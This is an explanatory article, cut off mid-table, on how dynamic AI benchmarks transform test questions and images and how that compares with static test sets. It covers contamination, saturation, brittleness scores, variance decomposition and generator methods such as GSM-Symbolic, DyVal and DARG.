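# Dynamic benchmarks made by transforming questions and images, compared with static test sets

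## Static test sets and how they go stale

A benchmark for AI models is a collection of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. An *item* is one question with its *gold answer* (the answer the benchmark counts as correct) and any accompanying image. In a *static test set*, the items stay fixed after publication, so a model released in 2026 answers the same questions as a model from 2021. GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school word problems, is static, as are most well-known tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A *dynamic benchmark* changes its items between evaluations. In some dynamic benchmarks, a program or an AI model rewrites existing questions by altering their wording, numbers or images under controlled rules. Researchers adopted this method because models memorise static sets and become too capable for those sets to test them well. However,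 rewriting has its own drawbacks and can easily lose the advantages of a fixed set.

Most obviously, a static test set lets people compare models. In 2026 AI developers announced solutions to several open mathematical problems, but outsiders could rarely tell how many problems a developer had tried, what the attempts had cost or how much a mathematician had guided the search. This made it hard to compare models from the announcements. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom responded with a fixed list of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Every model gets the same list, a budget of $300 per conjecture and no human help, and failures count as well as successes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 3% of the conjectures, and four other models solved none.

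A fixed set also lets its maintainers find and fix mistakes. FrontierMath, the parent project of that list, is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, from the research institute Epoch AI. The June 2026 changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the set. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a smaller case from January 2026. The grading program had mishandled one problem, so Epoch re-graded the answers it had on file. Another problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch corrected it and re-ran it on every model that had scored above 10%. These repairs are worthwhile because later models will be tested on the same items. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, yet many still had to be corrected or removed, so hand-written items are not an error-free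 standard for judging machine-made ones.

### Three weaknesses

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers train language models on text from the web, where static benchmarks are published. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. Suppose a test item tells the model to write a Python function that checks whether a number is prime. If the training data contain that sentence, the contamination is exact. If the test version differs only in an opening line that tells the model it is a helpful coding assistant, the contamination is "syntactic". Chen and colleagues count the second case as contamination but acknowledge that this is disputed, since a correct answer does not reveal whether the model recalled the solution or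 worked it out. The dispute matters for dynamic benchmarks because, if a reworded copy in the training data invalidates a test, rewording the test afterwards may not make it valid again.

Contamination is also hard to detect from scores alone. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scores 100% on it, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in the models' training data, OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities of the preceding three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol 5.5%. The lower scores suggest that the models had memorised material from the original test, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit.

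A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen even if no questions leak. The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, began as 50 research-level problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A few days after the launch, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave the best score as 6.3% and put most leading models at zero. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By September 2026, OpenAI had reported 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch keeps 41 of the surviving 43 problems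 private, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 of those 41, so only one problem is left to distinguish Astra from a better model.

The scores at the start and end of that climb come from slightly different tests. Epoch raised the models' token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write on a problem) tenfold in November 2025, and the June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If the official answers to those 19 problems could not be reached from the original wording, a solver who made no mistakes would have scored only about 62% on the original version. Some of the rise above 38% may therefore come from the corrections and removals. They don't explain the last part of the rise, because Sol and Astra were both tested on the corrected version.

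The limited evidence available suggests that the models did not memorise Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version of Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Epoch found the difference statistically insignificant, and a leak would have favoured the problems OpenAI could see. That comparison used an earlier model than Astra. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said in remarks relayed by 量子位 that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution came close to Pantone's own. Most likely the models got better at mathematics, in which case new problems of the same difficulty would not separate their scores again. Epoch turned to harder problems, including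 68 Erdős conjectures, on which Astra scores 3%.

The remaining weakness is *reliance on one wording or one image per item*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, points out that an exam for people has little reason to repeat a question in several phrasings, whereas language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. The choice of numbers can also mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics contest often reused in benchmarks, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore predicts little about how it will do on the same kind of problem with large numbers. Similarly, a model that correctly counts the cups on a table in a well-lit photograph taken from the front may miscount them in one taken from above.

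Only this weakness directly concerns *robustness*, the degree to which a model stays correct when an item changes in ways that should not matter. The top models on a saturated test may be perfectly robust. Contamination can be hard to distinguish from a lack of robustness, because a model that memorised the original question may fail on a paraphrase, and so may a model that never saw the question but cannot handle the new phrasing.

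### Defences that keep the items fixed

Maintainers can protect a test set without changing it. One old method, used by the language-understanding task collections GLUE and SuperGLUE, is to publish the questions, hide the answers, and score researchers' submissions centrally. Chen and colleagues object that this makes it difficult to check results independently and study errors closely. The questions are also still public, so anyone who wants to train on them can work out the answers.

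A private test set hides both the questions and the answers. FrontierMath currently has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. Outsiders must trust Epoch, the institute that holds the rest, and Epoch must trust whoever runs the model, because a model on a company's servers has to receive the questions. For this reason, Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through a different hosting company. A private holdout like Epoch's 20 problems gives some protection against a funder's privileged access, and private items can also help keep successive rounds of a benchmark comparable. Developers can also publish test data in encrypted form, so that programs collecting web text pick up nothing usable, but this protection is lost if someone leaks the key.

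A *canary string* is a unique string of characters placed in a test set's files so that developers can find those files in their training data and filter them out. BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, includes one. A model that can reproduce the string has very probably trained on the files. The method depends on developers' goodwill, because a developer who wants a higher score can ignore the string, or delete it and keep the questions.

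Investigators can also look for contamination after a model has been trained. If they have the training data, they can search it for runs of words that also occur in the test. Exact matching misses even light paraphrases, so some compare numerical representations of meaning instead. If they lack the data, as is usual with commercial models, they check whether the model can complete a test item from its first half, or whether it favours the original wording over a paraphrase. Chen and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind such checks, such as that a model assigns higher probability to memorised text, may not hold for every model and task.

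These measures address only contamination. Even a perfectly secret test set can saturate, and it contains only one version of each question.

### Three ways to make a benchmark dynamic

The most direct way to get new items is to collect newly published material. LiveBench draws on recent sources such as mathematics competitions from the past twelve months and adds questions every few months. LiveCodeBench gathers new programming problems from competition sites such as LeetCode. OpenAI's second ExploitBench is also a benchmark of this kind. The material should be new to a model whose training data end before it was published. However, Chen and colleagues note that competitions sometimes reuse old problems, and Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, add that a recent publication date alone does not guarantee a clean test set. Their own benchmark measures how well 80 models predict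 7,000 samples of newly published text, so it needs no questions or gold answers. Live benchmarks that use questions need gold answers, and someone has to keep collecting and checking new items.

Another way is to have people write items that current models get wrong. Dynabench, a web platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, works in rounds. A person writes an example and sees at once whether the target model gets it wrong, and other people then check that the example is fair. Developers can train a stronger model on the resulting examples and use it as the next target. (Chen and colleagues classify Dynabench under generation by language models, although its central idea is that people write the items.) This method directly addresses saturation, since an item that the model answers correctly does not count as a success for its writer. However, an item that is hard for the target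 model is not necessarily hard in general.

Transformation starts from items that already exist. The original is the *seed item*, each new item made from it is a *variant*, and a seed item with its variants forms an *item family*. Chen and colleagues give the general scheme. A static benchmark *D* consists of questions, expected answers and a scoring function. In round *t* a transformation *T*ₜ turns it into the set that models will actually face:

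*D*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*D*), for *t* = 1, …, *N*

A static test set is then the special case in which *T*ₜ changes nothing. For example, a seed item might give the price of a train ticket as 12 euros and require the price of five. A rewriter can turn this into a story about five friends who each buy a 12-euro ticket and want to know how much they spent together. The gold answer is still 60, so this is an *answer-preserving transformation*. Raising the price to 17 euros is an *answer-changing transformation*, and a person or program must supply the new gold answer of 85. Both kinds can produce many variants without waiting for the next competition, but the variants cannot easily cover material beyond that in the seed items.

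Some researchers use the word *bootstrapping* for building new test items out of existing ones. This is unrelated to the bootstrap in statistics, which resamples a data set to estimate the uncertainty of a result. One example is Vision-Language Bootstrapping, a method that transforms images and questions together. Its developers also measured how far image benchmarks overlap with training data.

Researchers were transforming test items before memorised benchmarks became a concern. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a set of photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, altered by fifteen kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The corruptions, which include noise, blur, fog and compression damage, don't change what a photograph shows, so the original labels still apply. CheckList, published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, applied a similar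 idea to text. One of its tests makes a change that shouldn't affect a prediction, such as swapping one city for another in a traveller's complaint about an airline, and counts a failure if the model classifies the sentiment differently. Both projects were designed to find brittle models, not to deal with leaked test items, and ImageNet-C is itself a static set, with the same corrupted pictures for every model. Later researchers also used such transformations to get around memorisation, so a lower score on a variant can now be a sign of either brittleness or memorisation of the original items.

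## What a score on transformed items measures

Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of published questions and 70% on rewritten versions of them. The model may have memorised the originals, the rewriting may have made the questions harder, or some of the rewritten questions may have wrong gold answers. How to interpret the 70% depends on the transformation and on how the model's errors are distributed across the variants. Researchers have proposed formal tools for describing both.

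### Criteria for a good transformation

The general scheme from Chen and colleagues, *D*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*D*), allows almost any transformation *T* of a seed dataset *D*. The seed dataset can be empty, in which case *T* builds every item from scratch, and *T* could turn every question into nonsense. Chen and colleagues therefore propose six criteria for judging a transformation.

*Correctness* is the agreement between the benchmark's gold answers and the true answers:

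correctness = average over *i* of *S*(*Y*ᵢ, *G*(*X*ᵢ))

Here *X*ᵢ and *Y*ᵢ are the transformed questions and their gold answers, and *G* is an "oracle" that always returns the correct answer. If the scoring function *S* gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, correctness is the share of items whose gold answer is right. If 30 of 1,000 gold answers are wrong, correctness is 0.97, and a model that made no mistakes would score 97%. A program can serve as the oracle for simple arithmetic. For most other material, someone has to pay experts, who can usually check only a sample.

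*Collision* is the overlap between rounds. It matters because developers can run a published transformation themselves and train on what comes out. The collision rate is

collision rate = average over all pairs *i* ≠ *j* of |*D*ᵢ ∩ *D*ⱼ| / |*D*|

Suppose each seed item has 20 possible variants and every round draws one of them at random. Any two rounds then share 5% of their items on average, but after 20 published rounds, about 64% of the items in the next round will already have appeared in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues' second measure of this overlap is the number of rounds it takes to reproduce every item of a given round. Both this measure and the collision rate count only identical items, so a variant that differs from an earlier one by a comma counts as new. Chen and colleagues regard training on a lightly reworded copy as contamination, so a test can be contaminated even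 if its collision rate is zero.

*Stability of complexity* should help users decide whether a lower score comes from contamination or from harder questions. Given some measure of complexity Ψ, Chen and colleagues define

stability = Var(Ψ(*D*ᵢ))

so that, despite the name, a high value means an unstable benchmark. For reasoning problems generated from random graphs, Ψ can be the complexity of the graph, but no measure works across subjects. The formula also has a gap. It compares the rounds with each other and leaves out the seed dataset. If every round adds the same two reasoning steps to every question, the variance is zero, yet every round is harder than the original. Anyone who wants to compare variants with originals also needs the difference Ψ(*D*ₜ) − Ψ(*D*).

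The other three criteria are simpler. *Scalability* is the number of items a transformation produces, relative to the size of the seed dataset and the cost in money, time or labour. *Diversity* is how much a transformed set differs from the seed dataset or from another transformed set. Comparing their word sequences is one way to measure it. *Interpretability* has no formula. It means that a person can follow how a variant was made, which saves money because someone who understands a rule can check the rule instead of every item. Chen and colleagues give no credit for interpretability to any of the seven benchmarks they class as generated by language models.

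It is hard to do well on all six at once. Heavy rewriting increases diversity, but it is also more likely to change the difficulty or make the gold answer wrong.

### Variance between items and within items

All six criteria concern the benchmark alone. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model behaves on the variants by splitting the variance of the model's results into two parts. Its software alters existing benchmark questions without changing their answers, for example by adding typos or extra spaces or by paraphrasing, and records whether the model gets each variant right.

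Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of item *i*'s variants that the model gets right, and let *m* be the average of these shares over all *N* items, each with the same number of variants. Because *Y* can only be 0 or 1, its total variance is *m*(1 − *m*). The two parts are:

between items: (1/*N*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *m*)² = (1/*N*) Σ*p*ᵢ² − *m*²

within items: (1/*N*) Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) = *m* − (1/*N*) Σ*p*ᵢ²

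When we add the between-item and within-item variances, the sums of squares cancel and leave the total variance, *m* − *m*². This is a case of the law of total variance: Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | item]) + E[Var(*Y* | item)]. The *brittleness score* is the within-item part, E[Var(*Y* | item)], divided by the total.

Take four items with five variants each:

| Item | Variants right | *p*ᵢ | (*p*ᵢ − *m*)² | *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) |
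|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.0225 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0.3025 | 0 |
| Average | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.1475 | 0.10 |

The total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, of which 0.1475 is between items and 0.10 is within them. The brittleness score is 0.10 / 0.2475, or about 0.40. Items 1 and 4 add nothing to the within-item variance, because the model is always right on one and always wrong on the other. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the within-item variances and divide by the sum of the total variances. The highest score for released models is about half.

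A model with a lower brittleness score can be less accurate. A model that gets half of the items right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording scores 0, with an accuracy of 50%. A model that gets nine out of ten variants of every item right scores 1, the maximum, with an accuracy of 90%. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, shows a similar contrast between two tasks on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently than each logic problem, but their results varied more from one table problem to the next.

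The score also mixes two kinds of sensitivity to wording. If a model is tested on five variants of each of five items and misses one variant per item, its accuracy is 80% and its brittleness score is 1. If it always misses the variant with typos, a round of typo variants scores 0% and every other round scores 100%. If it misses a different kind of variant on each item, every round scores 80%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates the two with a statistical model that has one term for the general effect of a wording and another for its effect on particular items. Adding items averages out the item-specific effects, but not the effect of a kind of wording that lowers the score on all items.

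A brittleness score also depends on which transformations are used. Messing tried four prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Those prompts didn't change the questions, whereas Brittlebench damages or rewrites their text.

### Random variation between runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Romanou and colleagues give a fuller formula with three parts: variance between items, variance between the variants of an item after averaging over runs, and variance between runs of the same variant. They ran each variant only once, so they could not separate the last two parts, and they therefore describe their within-item figure as an upper bound on the effect of the wording.

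The score of four out of five on item 2 in the table could have two explanations. The model may always succeed on four of the wordings and always fail on the fifth, or the wording may have no effect and the model may have an 80% chance of success each time. Asking each variant ten times would distinguish them, since the first model would get ten out of ten on four variants and zero on the other, while the second would get about eight on each.

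Evaluators can reduce this randomness, but not eliminate it, by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls it, to zero. Messing cites an experiment in which accuracy at temperature zero still varied between runs because of the computing infrastructure, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points. Temperature also affects where the noise comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8 most of the noise came from models giving different answers to the same question, and at 0.2 most of it came from differences between questions, while the total stayed about the same. With one run per variant, a change of temperature could therefore raise or lower a brittleness score even if the model's sensitivity to wording stayed the same.

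Having few variants per item lowers the brittleness score. The variance among five wordings of a question is, on average, only four fifths of the variance among all possible wordings. Wang gives a correction for the same problem with repeated answers, and the same algebra applies here if the variants are random draws. In the example, the correction moves 0.10 / (5 − 1) = 0.025 from the between-item part to the within-item part, and the brittleness score rises from 0.40 to about 0.51. The uncorrected score is right only if those five wordings are the only ones of interest, and uncorrected scores are not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of variants.

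### Average, worst case and best case

The four items also yield three success rates. The average accuracy, 55%, is the chance of a right answer to a random wording of a random item. The model gets one of the four items right on every variant, so a user could ignore the wording on 25% of the items. It gets three right on at least one variant, so it can get 75% of the items right given a suitable wording (or a lucky run). A claim about robustness should rest on the 25%, while the 75% is more relevant to whether the model can solve such problems at all. The 25% and the 75% also depend on the number of variants, because adding more can only lower the first and raise the second.

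A static test set has one wording per item. If its makers had picked one of the five wordings of each item at random, the model would have had a 0.32 probability of scoring 75%, 0.56 of scoring 50%, and 0.12 of scoring 25%, but it could not have scored 55%, its average across all the wordings.

Adding variants of the same items makes the average more precise, but less so than adding the same number of unrelated questions would. Suppose a benchmark has 100 seed items with the same mix of success rates as the four above. The standard error of the average (its typical sampling error) is 5.0 percentage points with one wording per item and 4.0 points with ten. Treating the 1,000 variants as unrelated questions would give a standard error of 1.6 points, which is far too low.

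The right standard error depends on what the score is meant to represent. NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The standard error of 4.0 points applies to the wider population. For a claim about only those 100 seed items, in any wording, it is 1.0 point. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the wider population. Transformation produces many new wordings but no new seed items, so it mostly helps with claims about the existing seed items.

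### Why a score can drop

An item that a model gets right in the original wording but wrong in all five variants contributes 5/36 to the sum behind the within-item part. So does an item that the model gets right in every wording except one garbled variant. The brittleness score therefore cannot distinguish probable memorisation from a single bad variant. A fall in average accuracy is just as ambiguous, because it has five main possible causes, each of which calls for a different control.

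*Chance* is the easiest to rule out, with repeated runs and paired comparisons. Wang calculates the effect of these methods for models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. If we treat two models' scores as independent, they must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same approach suits transformed items, because each variant can be paired with its original. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

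The choice of seed items can also make scores drop by chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any item right, and researchers transform only the items it got right. The model scores 100% on the originals by construction and about 80% on the variants, even if the transformation has no effect. Researchers can avoid this by choosing seed items without looking at the model's answers, or by running the model on the originals again.

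*Wrong gold answers* lower the scores of strong models the most. If 5% of the variants have a wrong gold answer, a model that would have scored 90% gets about 85.5%, and one that would have scored 50% gets about 47.5%. Researchers can control for this by having experts check the variants independently and then re-scoring the models without the faulty ones. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 variants made by the four kinds of change most likely to destroy information, such as splitting words and deleting small ones. GPT-5 found only five failures, including one where a split broke up "greater than", which would be far too few to explain a drop of several points. However, it agreed with human experts on only 94% of the cases both had judged. If the disagreements were about whether a variant had lost information, the experts must have found considerably more failures than GPT-5 did.

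*Harder items* can lower scores even without contamination or mistakes in the gold answers. Changing the price of a train ticket from 12 euros to 1,237.45 euros keeps the reasoning the same but makes the arithmetic harder. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Bean and colleagues suggest having the model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program then evaluates. A longer story around the same sum makes the reading harder, and that effect is more difficult to remove. Human ratings of the difficulty of originals and variants may be a poor control, because NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels in GPQA-Diamond, a science test, were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models. A better control is a model that was never exposed to the originals. If it also scores lower on the variants, memorisation cannot explain that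 drop.

Robustness tests aim to measure *sensitivity to wording*. To isolate it, researchers need variants that keep the facts, numbers and reasoning steps, and they need to try the same changes on newly written questions, which the model cannot have memorised. Awkward wording is not always easy to distinguish from a harder question. In Brittlebench's default setting, each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos, which would make the text harder for a person to read too. Testing people on the same variants would show how much of the drop in scores is specific to models. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrases may instead standardise the text and make it easier for other models, which could hide a real weakness.

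Researchers also disagree about whether particular changes of wording matter much. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that no single type of change was consistently harder than the others, and that the changes acted mostly as noise that left the task intact. It also found that models were far more robust than a random baseline. If changes of wording are mostly noise, a lower score on one batch of variants is weak evidence of a specific weakness, and researchers should average over many batches.

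Dynamic benchmarks should expose drops in score caused by *lost memorisation*. The cleanest control compares two copies of one model, only one of which has trained on the original items. Suppose the trained copy falls from 80% on the originals to 65% on the transformed items, and the untrained copy falls from 60% to 55%. The untrained copy's 5-point drop must come from other causes, which leaves 10 points of the trained copy's 15-point drop to attribute to lost memorisation. Such experiments can also measure the transformation itself. Its *fidelity* is the share of items on which an uncontaminated model has the same result before and after transformation. Its *contamination resistance* is the share of transformed items on which training on the originals does not change the result.

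Outsiders usually cannot obtain an untrained copy of a released model, and they rarely know what it trained on. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) measured how much the performance of code-writing models changed when their input did. Without the training data, according to the paper, this sensitivity cannot definitively separate memorisation from generalisation. A steady score also does not prove that a model never trained on the test items, because it may still recognise a memorised problem after a slight change. The best available alternative is to apply the same transformation to old seed items and to new ones written after the model's training cutoff. A larger drop on the old items then points to memorisation, provided that the two sets are equally difficult and equally easy to transform.

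## Ways of transforming text questions

Each variant needs a correct gold answer, and the techniques for transforming text differ mainly in how they get one. Some calculate it with a program. Others keep the original question's answer and use a language model to check whether it still fits. Calculation is safer, but it works only for questions that a program can solve.

### Templates

To make a template, someone takes a word problem, replaces its names and numbers with variables, and writes a formula for the answer. Suppose the seed item is about Ana, who bakes 40 rolls, sells 3 bags of 8 rolls each and shares the rest equally among 4 cafés. How many rolls does each café get? With *T* rolls, *B* bags, *S* rolls per bag and *C* cafés, the formula is

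answer = (*T* − *B* × *S*) / *C*

A program then draws new values at random:

| Draw | *T* | *B* | *S* | *C* | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed item | 40 | 3 | 8 | 4 | (40 − 24) / 4 | 4 |
| Variant 1 | 60 | 4 | 9 | 3 | (60 − 36) / 3 | 8 |
| Variant 2 | 75 | 5 | 7 | 8 | (75 − 35) / 8 | 5 |
| Impossible | 40 | 6 | 8 | 4 | (40 − 48) / 4 | −2 |
| Awkward | 50 | 3 | 8 | 4 | (50 − 24) / 4 | 6.5 |

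In the fourth draw, Ana sells 48 rolls but has only 40, so each café gets minus two. In the last draw, each café gets six and a half. The formula produces a number in both cases, so the template must also require that *T* is greater than *B* × *S* and that *C* divides the remainder exactly. The program redraws until the numbers meet both conditions.

A template's gold answers are right only if its formula and conditions fit the story. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues made 100 templates from GSM8K questions. Software confirmed that the original numbers met each template's conditions and that its formula gave the original answer. People read ten variants of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two of the tested models got right. The team also kept the new numbers close to the original ranges, so that the variants would test reasoning rather than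 long arithmetic. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) applies the same idea to MATH, a set of competition problems, by turning each item into three functions that draw the inputs, write the question and compute the answer.

Conditions can use up much of the supply. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print a GSM-Symbolic template about a cook who peels and then sautés some food. Its ranges allow 20,160 combinations of numbers, but the total has to be divisible by both the number peeled per minute and the number sautéed per batch. Only 2,096 combinations pass. Changing the cook's name and the food multiplies that figure without changing the arithmetic. (One of the foods is clams, which nobody peels. Conditions on numbers cannot catch that sort of mistake.)

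Once someone has checked a template, generating variants from it takes almost no effort. Writing the templates takes the most work, and language models can now do it. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes TemplateGSM, which contains 7,473 templates written by GPT-4 and about 7.47 million problems generated from them. That is roughly a thousand problems per template, so one wrong formula can produce a thousand wrong gold answers. Running the formula as code checks the arithmetic, but not whether the formula matches the story in the problem.

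Researchers usually draw a template's variants at random. Mondorf and colleagues instead search for the ones that a particular model finds hardest. Their program changes one slot of the template at a time and keeps the variants on which the model's written solution differs most from its solutions to variants it got right. They measure this difference by comparing either the texts or the model's internal activations, and the second method requires access to the model's weights. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic templates, the activation measure ranked a wrongly answered variant above a correctly answered one 80% of the time. The search produced drops in accuracy up to five times as large as random draws did. The resulting accuracy score is closer to the model's worst case than to its average. It helps to find a model's weaknesses, but it is a poor basis for ranking models, since each model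 gets its own variants.

### Generated problems

A generator can also build problems without any seed items. *DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with *directed acyclic graphs*, which are sets of points joined by arrows that never loop back. For an arithmetic problem, the program starts with random numbers between 1 and 10 and combines them by random operations, with rules that exclude illegal steps such as division by zero. A small graph might have the starting values A = 6, B = 4 and C = 3, then D = A + B and E = D × C. The program calculates that E is 30 and describes the graph one point at a time (the value of A is 6, the value of D comes from adding A and B, and so on). The question is what E equals. A harder version gives the sentences in random order, so D may appear before A and B.

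The same method produces seven kinds of task, including linear equations, true-or-false logic and finding a path through a network. Users set the difficulty by making the graph deeper or wider, adding extra links, or mixing in irrelevant descriptions. For the tasks with tree-shaped graphs, Zhu and colleagues define four levels. Their formula for the chance that two random trees are identical also gives the number of possible trees, here for six operations and ten starting values:

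| Level | Depth and width | Operations | Starting values | Possible trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 × 10² = 600 |
| D2 | 3, 2 | 3 | 4 | 6³ × 10⁴ ≈ 2.2 million |
| D3 | 3, 3 | 4 | 9 | 6⁴ × 10⁹ ≈ 1.3 trillion |
| D4 | 4, 2 | 7 | 8 | 6⁷ × 10⁸ ≈ 28 trillion |

Zhu and colleagues illustrate their formula with the D4 settings, where repeats are extremely unlikely. (They put the chance of two identical trees at about 10⁻¹⁵, although the formula gives 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.) Repeats are much more likely at D1, so these easier problems are also easier to memorise. Their test sets have 500 items, and without extra links or descriptions, about 57% of the trees in a second D1 set would already have appeared in the first.

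In the original tests, accuracy mostly fell from D1 to D4, so the difficulty settings worked. Four models, including WizardMath-13B, scored zero on every task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these models' good results elsewhere may come from contamination or poor training data. But the models more likely failed to give their answers in the required format, because random guessing would score about 50% on the tasks with only two possible answers.

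DyVal's wording is stiff. Zhu and colleagues considered having GPT-4 turn the graphs into stories but decided against it because they could not easily verify the results. A later generator, iGSM, uses rules to write questions that are closer to ordinary word problems. It describes a graph of quantities in sentences like those of GSM8K, shuffles the sentences, and sets the difficulty by the number of operations needed. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), iGSM has more than 90 trillion distinct solution patterns, even ignoring differences in numbers, names and sentence order.

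*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extends generation to 44 kinds of task, from adding up lists to Sudoku. A generator takes size settings and a random seed (the number that starts the random draws) and outputs a problem. The benchmark calculates the answers to simple tasks directly. For puzzles, a solver either confirms that there is exactly one solution or lists them all, and the scoring program accepts any solution on the list. In the N-Queens puzzle, for example, the task is to place *N* queens on an *N* × *N* chessboard so that none attacks another. The standard 8 × 8 board has 92 solutions, so a benchmark that accepted only one would mark the other 91 wrong.

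Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, also gets harder with size. Solving it with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255. A model has to write out every move, so Srivastava and colleagues shrink any puzzle whose solution would not fit within the model's output limit. This avoids penalising a model for running out of space, but two models with different limits may face puzzles of different sizes.

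BeyondBench relies on a large number of possible problems to protect against contamination. Srivastava and colleagues put this number at more than 10¹⁵ for every task, and at more than 10¹⁸ for Tower of Hanoi, based on 3 to 12 disks, pegs named with letters and random starting positions. The Tower of Hanoi figure looks too high. With three pegs, one letter per peg and a fixed goal, those settings allow about 12 billion problems, or about 800,000 if problems that differ only in their letters are counted once. That is still plenty for a test. A more practical weakness is that all the published experiments used the same random seed. Anyone who runs the generator with that seed and the same settings gets the same items, so the benchmark is dynamic only if its users change the seed.

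Srivastava and colleagues also report that models that score over 90% on static test sets such as GSM8K reach only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks. But the comparison uses BeyondBench's hardest group of puzzles, which are not equivalent to grade-school word problems, so the gap is weak evidence of memorisation.

### Altering the structure of an existing item

Generated puzzles may have little in common with the benchmark they are supposed to replace. *DARG* (Zhang, Chen and Yang, 2024) stays closer to it by having GPT-4 Turbo extract the graph of solution steps from an existing benchmark question. For Ana's rolls, the steps would be to multiply 3 by 8, subtract the result from 40 and divide by 4. A program evaluates the graph, and if the result differs from the benchmark's answer, GPT-4 Turbo tries again.

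Fixed rules then make the graph deeper, wider or numerically harder. The 40 rolls might become 25 white rolls and 15 brown ones, which adds a step. The program recalculates the answer, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a new question from the altered graph in the style of the original benchmark. A language model then checks the new question by writing and running code to solve it. If its result does not match the answer from the graph, GPT-4 Turbo revises the question. Only questions this checker can solve get through, which limits how hard the benchmark can become.

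Zhang and colleagues applied DARG to word problems, a test of social bias, navigation instructions and bracket matching. Claude 3 Opus answered 95% of the original GSM8K questions correctly, but its accuracy dropped by 54.2% when the graphs were made four steps deeper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contamination may partly explain such drops, but the deeper questions are also harder by design.

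RE-IMAGINE, from 2025, takes a similar route through Python code and automates more kinds of change. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, start with GSM8K questions for which a language model has already written a solution program. They keep a question only if the program gives the gold answer and its constants match the numbers in the text. They then change the program, run it to get the new answer and put the change back into words. Applied to Ana's rolls, the changes might look like this:

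| Change | New or altered text | Answer |
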